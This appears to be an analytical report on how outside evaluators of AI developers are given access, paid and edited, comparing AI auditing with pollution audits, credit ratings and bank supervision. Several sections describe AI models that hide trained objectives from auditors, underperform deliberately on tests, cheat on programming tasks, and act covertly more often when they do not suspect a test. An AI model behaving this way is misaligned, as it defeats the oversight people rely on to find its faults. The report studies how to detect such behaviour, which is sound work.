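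If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can look for other evidence. The monitor's records might show a two-week gap in alerts. Apollo could then publish the gap as its own finding, subject to OpenAI's usual redactions, without relying on the engineer.

If Apollo can't find such evidence, it can ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said, and publish the statement if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to leave the statement out, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

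One advantage of the rule is that a formal confirmation is much stronger evidence than the anonymous quotations in Gladstone AI's reports, and OpenAI would be accountable for what it confirmed.

Its effect depends on the kind of statement. Apollo can often publish facts that leave a trace in a computer system, because it may be able to find the trace. Suppose the engineer adds that a manager had the monitor switched off to meet a deadline. The manager may have given the instruction aloud, so OpenAI would have to confirm an embarrassing statement about itself while California is suing it over its safety culture, and its lawyers would have good reason to object. Apollo will therefore find it hardest to publish anything about pressure, motives and ignored warnings, the subjects on which interviews are most valuable.

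Asking for confirmation may also expose the source. If only five people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could narrow its search to them as soon as Apollo asked. Apollo could protect the engineer by not asking, but then it couldn't publish the statement.

Readers can learn something from a refusal, but not much. Suppose 80% of the statements Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm are true, and OpenAI turns down all the false ones and a quarter of the true ones. Out of 100 statements, it would turn down 20 false ones and 20 true ones, so a reader who heard of a refusal should think the statement equally likely to be true or false. A company that refused to confirm anything would reveal even less about each statement, but the number of refusals would look bad.

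Under a different rule, Apollo could keep more of the evidence by publishing unconfirmed statements marked as such, saying whether the speaker witnessed the event and printing OpenAI's reply alongside. Newspapers handle disputed claims this way. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV. These would protect sources better, but assessors would still need permission to publish what they heard.

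### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees' willingness to talk also depends on what they think will happen to them afterwards. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had violated "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

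Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety in private as a result. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a company's rules on sensitive information by sending it to an evaluator, even one the company invited. To judge whether dismissal was fair, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, who had authorised the collaboration and whether OpenAI treats similar breaches the same way when no evaluator is involved. OpenAI has not made this public, and the former employees have an interest in how people see their departure.

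Zvi writes that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident and later criticised the November agreements as making it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why the auditors were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer. This part of his account is more useful than his inferences about why he lost his job, because he saw these events himself.

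Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could make interviews less informative. Suspecting that OpenAI punished someone for talking to evaluators could be enough to keep an employee quiet. If worried staff become more reluctant to talk than others, assessors will hear from an unusually contented group. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling employees in writing what they may share with each assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. An assessor could help by reporting how many people it asked to interview, how many OpenAI approved and how many of those agreed.

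### Who pays the assessors

METR relies on donors. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because commitments can cover several years, but METR can afford to turn down a developer's money. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of a model.

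METR still faces some pressure when its money comes from donors. They probably value its inside view of the developers, so if METR lost access, it could eventually lose funding as well as information. Some donors may also prefer alarming reports, but METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk, which is some evidence that it does not simply write what those donors want.

An assessor may soften a report to protect other assessors' access, even if it cares about neither its income nor its own access. The Indian Express reports that METR and Redwood acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings. Their motive was public-spirited, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

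Vals AI, a commercial tester in San Francisco, relies on investors. It announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. The investment gives it time before it has to earn that much from customers. But investors eventually expect a return, and a tester that gets most of its income from AI developers would find it hard to offend several of them at once.

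Anthropic directly pays for the work of Faculty, the London tester that is now part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic considers the work too urgent to wait for a better system, but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out the contrast between that view and the current arrangement. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, though it could have used part of its $1 billion to start a pooled fund.

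Anthropic's update on evaluators also says that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Faculty meets this standard depends on whether it is judged alone or together with Accenture. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, an average of $200 million a year, that would be far below 10% of Accenture's annual revenue, the lower of the usual warning thresholds for audit firms. But Faculty is much smaller, and its evaluators' jobs may depend on the Anthropic contract.

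Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. It has a reason to find faults, because it would suffer if a client's AI system caused a disaster, but it would also lose business if its report frightened clients away from AI. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust them. When Anthropic announced the partnership, however, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

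Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that even an unpaid auditor has to consider whether an unfavourable report will make its business "dry up". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point to Reuters about access.

### Rules from outside

Under the Illinois law that will require annual audits from 2028, the developer selects and pays the auditor. A duty to hire an auditor also does not by itself guarantee that the auditor controls the final text.

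The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. An evaluator could cite the code when asking for more than a few days with a model. Better access would make the evaluation more informative, but it would not determine who chooses the evaluator, who pays or who edits the report.

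Licensing would reduce developers' control over who assesses them. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that the government license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Congress members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, included such organisations in the FRONTIER Act, a bill they introduced in July 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that sets up a framework for these organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed both California bills in August and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them.

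Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A regulator that could withdraw a licence would give evaluators a reason to be strict. But if a developer can choose any licensed evaluator and pays its fees, evaluators will still compete for that developer's approval. Licensing would work only if evaluators valued the licence more than the next contract and the regulator noticed when an evaluation was too lenient. The problem Freedman identifies is real, but he is also defending a federal bill that Fathom helped draft.

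The evaluators' own demands would do the most to limit developers' editing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, says that evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including Geoffrey Hinton. Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier lack full editorial control because they need approval to publish. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer, although the November redactions show how much a developer can remove without controlling the conclusions. Apollo's attestation rule gives OpenAI a veto over some of what its staff say.

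The letter is more permissive about payment. It says that developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. A developer could still pay a fixed fee. These conditions rule out the most direct kinds of influence, but the hope of another contract could still influence an evaluator.

The letter leaves selection to the developers but asks them to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them say publicly where they disagree. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly evaluator. If OpenAI allowed METR and Apollo to examine the same training run, for instance, readers could see from any difference in their conclusions where the evidence was uncertain. At present, each of OpenAI's four assessors has a separate task. The letter also asks for protection from retaliation,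 which matters to evaluators who fear losing access. But its conditions are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes them can invite evaluators who didn't sign.

Editorial control matters more in AI than in fields with settled methods. A financial auditor can report that accounts meet a published standard, and readers know roughly what the auditor checked. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that the study of whether people could lose control of AI has no comparable standards, and that developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra therefore warns against relying on evaluators' opaque judgment and wants the evidence itself to be public. On this view, rules on editing need to protect an assessor's evidence as well as its conclusions. A rule that protected only the conclusions would have permitted every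 cut that Anthropic made to METR's November report.

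## Experiments on deeper access and on auditors' independence

METR and Apollo Research work under limits on both access and publication, so it is hard to tell from their reports which limit matters more. Experiments can separate their effects. To study access, researchers can hide a known fault in a model, give auditors different tools and count how often they find it. Studying independence requires real auditors who have a reason to please their clients, and the strongest evidence comes from pollution control and finance.

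### Searching for planted faults

An auditing game is a search for a planted fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by cheating and to hide that aim. Four teams then tried to discover the aim without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

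Three out of four is a good result, but four teams are too few to support a general claim, and they all examined the same model with the same hidden aim. If every team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%. The result is even weaker evidence about the effect of access. If one team had less access than the other three, a single failure would fall on that team one time in four even if access made no difference. The game does show that skilled people can sometimes find an aim that a model conceals, which was not certain beforehand.

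Another game supports the case for deeper access. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough for the auditors in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them fellows or employees of Anthropic, therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden habits and not admit to it. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. Others give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which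 made almost 12,000 investigations in all. It made ten guesses at the habit after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
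| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They work by taking the model out of its usual role, and they helped only when a second AI model produced many varied prompts for the agent to try. On its own, the agent did not use the raw-text tool at all in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

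The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the versions with the tougher training against confession. The honesty tool hurt results because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

White-box tools did sometimes help. One of them, which translates activations into recognisable topics, raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 on a version that was sceptical of AI regulation, because it suggested regulation as a subject to ask about. But two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15 out of 16 on the same version. With a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the topic tool correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still missed the cheating because it asked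 only general questions about code and puzzles. An assessor with the same access but no good way to turn a clue into a test would have the same trouble.

These results don't show that ordinary public access is enough. Chatbot users generally can't switch off the chat format or write the first words of the model's answer, so an assessor may need the developer's permission even for tools that Sheshadri and colleagues classify as black-box. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might make better use of white-box evidence. The researchers created each habit through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during a model's main training.

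The scoring was generous too. The agent knew that every model had a hidden problem, whereas a real assessor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Because the comparison included no clean models, the success rates don't measure false alarms. An assessor that published ten accusations, nine of them wrong, would soon lose its readers' trust.

Even with this help, the agent found the hidden habit in only 22% of attempts on the hardest type of model, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is a 50% chance of a flaw and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If an auditor who finds 22% of flaws reports none, the chance of a flaw is still 0.39 ÷ 0.89 = 44%. With an auditor who finds 58%, it falls to 0.21 ÷ 0.71 = 30%. Choosing the right tool therefore matters, but a clean report from either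 auditor would not be very reassuring.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, argues for white-box tools for a narrower purpose, to catch models that behave better because they recognise a test. An assessor who can read the chain of thought will notice if the model mentions the test there. If it doesn't, the assessor may have to look at the model's activations.

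The best evidence for this argument comes from Apollo's project with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited o3's reasoning while it worked. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the share of cases in which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Someone who relied on o3's unedited behaviour would have seen little more than half the covert actions it took when it wasn't thinking about tests. Ordinary users can't edit a model's reasoning, so this is a clear case of outsiders learning something important through access that black-box testing doesn't give.

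Editing text is not strictly white-box access, though. For evidence from activations, Apollo relies on Anthropic's work on its own models. Using tools that interpret activations, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which it said so. The tools can be wrong, and a sign of suspicion doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But when Anthropic suppressed the relevant activations in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, which is stronger evidence that suspicion affects behaviour.

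Apollo wants assessors to have, at minimum, access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes parity, meaning that if a developer's own evaluators used a kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from all of this. Parity is still a strong proposal because it doesn't depend on white-box tools being better in general. If Anthropic needed to suppress activations to trust its own tests, an outsider can't properly check those tests without doing the same.

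Apollo's case and the AuditBench results are compatible. The AuditBench agent had to guess an unknown habit from a vast range of possibilities, and asking varied questions worked best. Activations may help with the much more specific question of an assessor who already has a test result and wants to know whether the model behaved better because it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that an interface can let assessors run some white-box tests without handling the weights, which developers might worry about being stolen.

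### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The AuditBench agent had no client and no prospect of future contracts, so its results don't show whether a real auditor would report what they found. Testing that requires many auditors, a change in their incentives that they did not choose, and a separate way to measure the truth. Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, met all three conditions.

Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But everyone involved told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party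 Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system at some plants and not others. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random choice, 233 of these came under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

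- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid more for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

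Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups, and the differences were large.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks of soot and dust that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
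| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and re-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | About −0.09 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the readings scatter, and the minus signs mean that auditors reported less pollution than the colleges found. Under the old rules, auditors put 93% of plants within the limit for soot and dust, while the re-checks found 59% above it. False readings were most often just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

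Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the main explanation can't be that better auditors chose to work under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues also compared auditors' readings with re-checks within the same firm. That result is less certain, because the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations with a margin of error that included zero.

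About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

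The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't establish how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer some clues, though neither was randomized. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Audit firms that had recently had an unexpected re-check at a plant under the old rules also reported more accurately at such plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another, because auditors could easily take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody re-checked their work, and even with re-checks they would still want a reputation for leniency unless they were assigned to plants at random.

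Auditors in both groups could enter the plants and take samples. The old system failed because its auditors had little reason to measure honestly and often too little money to measure at all, and more access would not have fixed either problem. The fee complicates the comparison because some of the improvement may have come from auditors having enough money to do the job. Among AI assessors, the nearest equivalent to an underfunded auditor is a team that is willing to test thoroughly but has only a week.

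The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call both figures tentative. They followed the reform for only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

### Credit ratings and private information

Incentives changed in Gujarat while access stayed the same, whereas American law twice changed who had access in the credit rating business. Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000, restricted private briefings of analysts and investors but let companies keep briefing rating agencies. The agencies therefore kept a kind of privileged access that analysts and investors had just lost.

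Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, compared how share prices responded to rating changes before and after the rule. Both downgrades and upgrades had a much greater effect afterwards. The natural explanation is that investors now learned things from ratings that they used to hear elsewhere. Ratings could have become more informative to investors because everyone else knew less, even if the agencies knew no more than before. The result therefore supports the value of having access that others lack, but it doesn't show that ratings became more accurate. Other events of the period, such as the collapse of Enron in 2001, could also have made investors quicker to react to bad news.

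The Dodd-Frank Act removed the agencies' exemption in October 2010, which allowed a test in the opposite direction. *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* (Ederington, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found that share prices responded significantly to rating changes before the removal but not after it. For a sense of scale, an older study it cites, by Holthausen and Leftwich (1986), found that a company's shares lost 2.66% over the two days around a downgrade and barely moved after an upgrade. A general trend towards more volatile markets could explain the rise after 2000 but not the drop after 2010, so the two findings are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

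Bond prices, unlike share prices, kept responding to rating changes after 2010. Ederington and colleagues attribute this to rules that allow some banks, pension funds and insurers to hold only highly rated bonds. When an agency downgrades a bond, some of them have to sell, even if the downgrade tells them nothing new. The response was strongest where a rating crossed the line between "investment grade" and "speculative", as one would expect if the rules were responsible. Something similar could happen in AI if insurers or government buyers start to require a good assessment. Customers would then react strongly to an assessor's verdict whether or not the assessor knew anything they didn't.

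After the agencies lost their exemption, their warnings also came later. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that downgrades began to follow companies' public disclosures instead of preceding them. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017), a summary of the same research, suggests that the agencies had lost access to bad news in particular. If so, privileged access had been giving investors earlier warnings, even though the companies paid for the ratings.

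Dodd-Frank changed much else in finance, so there is another possible explanation. Ederington and colleagues cite Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), who found that after the Act agencies gave lower ratings, raised more false warnings and issued less informative downgrades. Investors might have stopped responding to downgrades because the agencies issued them too readily, rather than because the agencies knew less. The loss of access and the rise in false alarms could both be real, and their effects on share prices are difficult to separate.

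Evidence on payment is less favourable to the agencies. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The internal team that monitored ratings made more accurate judgments than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same firm, so better access for the firm as a whole can't explain the difference.

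Rating agencies paid by investors also used to downgrade before those paid by issuers, but *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* found that this lead had weakened and that each group had begun to anticipate the other. The researchers attribute this to issuer-paid agencies improving when tighter regulation threatened their market power. Share prices still fell more after a downgrade from an investor-paid agency. Payment by issuers therefore seems to cause a bias that outside pressure can reduce, and investors seem to allow for some of the remaining bias.

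Ke and Yu found that analysts who pleased managers forecast more accurately, but this is weaker evidence about whether access helps than the rule changes of 2000 and 2010. Ke and Yu did not randomly assign analysts to please managers, and analysts who are good at reading managers may also be good at forecasting, with or without a private briefing. Congress and regulators imposed the rule changes on analysts and agencies regardless of skill.

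### Resident bank examiners

There is also some evidence on resident bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the banks with resident examiners, asked David Beim to find out what it should learn from the crisis. Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, worked with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents through the summer of 2009. The report was confidential until a commission investigating the crisis obtained it by subpoena and put it online.

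In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that the review had found "excessive deference to banks". Supervisors were less aggressive in looking for and following up on problems, and many were afraid to speak up. He distinguished this deference from a stronger kind of capture, in which a regulator actively gives companies what they want, and said he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* adds that, according to the report, in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed that a non-confrontational style helped them do their jobs.

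Beim thought the examiners were partly right about this. Banks have to hand over whatever data a regulator demands, but the data don't show the strategy behind a set of trades. To learn that, examiners have to talk to the people who made the trades, and Beim thought bankers who feel under attack supply only the facts. When he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust around 1980, the New York Fed sent a team to learn about swaps, then a new financial product. He spent several hours explaining them, and the officials still left with only an elementary understanding.

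Beim also blamed a culture of deference to superiors and officials' hopes of better-paid jobs at banks. One of the eight senior officials he had worked with later joined the finance company GE Capital, and Beim thought that prospect must have been at the back of the man's mind. That is a guess about one person's motives and proves little. His main proposal was to make all regulators wait three years after leaving before they could work in the industry they had regulated. He also wanted to hire more independent-minded staff and reward them for disagreeing.

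The report has serious gaps as evidence on embedding. It covered one institution, with no comparison group of examiners who worked from a distance, and it was written to find faults after a disaster that almost nobody had predicted. An army-like hierarchy would make examiners timid wherever they worked. The report can't establish that working among bankers caused the deference, or how many problems examiners missed because of it.

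The New York Fed's experience still casts doubt on whether legal powers would be enough to keep AI assessors independent. Its examiners did not need a bank's permission to publish, and banks had to answer their questions. The examiners deferred to the banks anyway, because they wanted understanding that no law could force the banks to provide. An AI assessor who wants to know why an engineer trained a model in a certain way also depends on goodwill, and has much weaker legal powers. Anthropic's comparison with banking therefore supports embedding assessors as a way to learn more, but it also gives a reason to expect them to defer to developers.

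### Which results apply to AI assessors

The finding most likely to apply to AI assessments is that the same auditor reports differently when its incentives change. Several industries provide evidence for it, and it doesn't depend on the technical details of pollution or debt. But a reform like Gujarat's would probably produce a smaller improvement in AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented their readings, and nobody has credibly accused METR or Apollo of anything similar. If an AI assessor only softens a few sentences, there is less to correct.

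The old Gujarat system is a warning about mandatory audits. It required auditors to be qualified, limited repeat work and penalized false reports, but it still produced bad information because each plant chose and paid its auditor. The coming Illinois audit law also lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors. It might work better, since there are few AI auditors and a scandal could ruin one. Duflo and colleagues think reputation helps more in concentrated markets, but they add that, without a regulator's oversight, reporting has not stayed reliably honest even in very concentrated American markets.

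Random assignment is harder in AI because assessors specialize, and there may be only one qualified team for a given review. Of METR, SecureBio and Irregular, for example, only SecureBio would be a sensible choice to review biological risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, so that new teams have to learn a client's affairs less often, but this would also give assessors more time to grow close to the client.

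Assigning assessors and paying them centrally would also leave them dependent on the developer's cooperation. A Gujarat auditor could test a factory's wastewater even if the manager disliked him, but an embedded assessor needs engineers to explain things, and a developer can be slow and unhelpful without breaking any rule. If the developer could not choose the assessor, the assessor would no longer fear losing the next contract but would still have the reasons for deference that Beim described.

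AI assessments would have to be re-checked more often than the Gujarat audits. In Gujarat, 20% of readings were re-checked, so an auditor whose work included 15 readings had a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) that none would be. At the same rate, an AI assessor who published four reports a year would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴), so a regulator might have to re-check half of the reports or more. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could also commission the re-checks.

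A bigger obstacle is deciding what a re-check should compare. Two chemists who sample the same pipe in the same month should get similar numbers, but two AI assessors can disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, and no instrument can settle it. Unlike an earnings forecast or a credit rating, a judgment that a catastrophe is very unlikely could be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing. It is therefore impossible to pay assessors for accuracy on the most important questions, and paying them to agree with a second assessor could encourage both to give the conventional answer.

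Planting faults could partly solve this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer sometimes changes something on purpose to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could test AI assessors this way by having a developer switch off a monitor for a week, in a safe setting, or by slipping a model like those in AuditBench into a set of models for testing. Because the regulator would know the right answer, it could count missed faults and, if some of the systems were clean, false alarms. If the assessor's report then went through the usual editing, the regulator could also see whether the finding stayed in. The method measures performance only on faults that someone thought to plant, and real faults may be much harder to recognise.

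Researchers will also struggle to repeat the Gujarat experiment with so few companies. If a regulator applied new rules to two developers chosen at random from four, there would be only six possible pairs. Even if the rules made no difference, the chosen pair would have the most honest reports one time in six. Randomising individual assessments instead of whole companies would give a larger sample, but an assessor who worked under both sets of rules would be dealing with the same developer each time and might stay polite throughout. The studies of rating agencies suggest another approach, which is to compare assessments from before and after a law or contract suddenly changes one developer's terms of access, provided that someone has kept records of both.

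Honest reports reduce danger only if somebody acts on them. In Gujarat, the regulator ordered closure, threatened it, or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, but the others mostly didn't. An AI developer that reads an accurate and embarrassing report will also have to choose whether to fix the problems, and no regulator yet has a comparable record of penalising AI developers.
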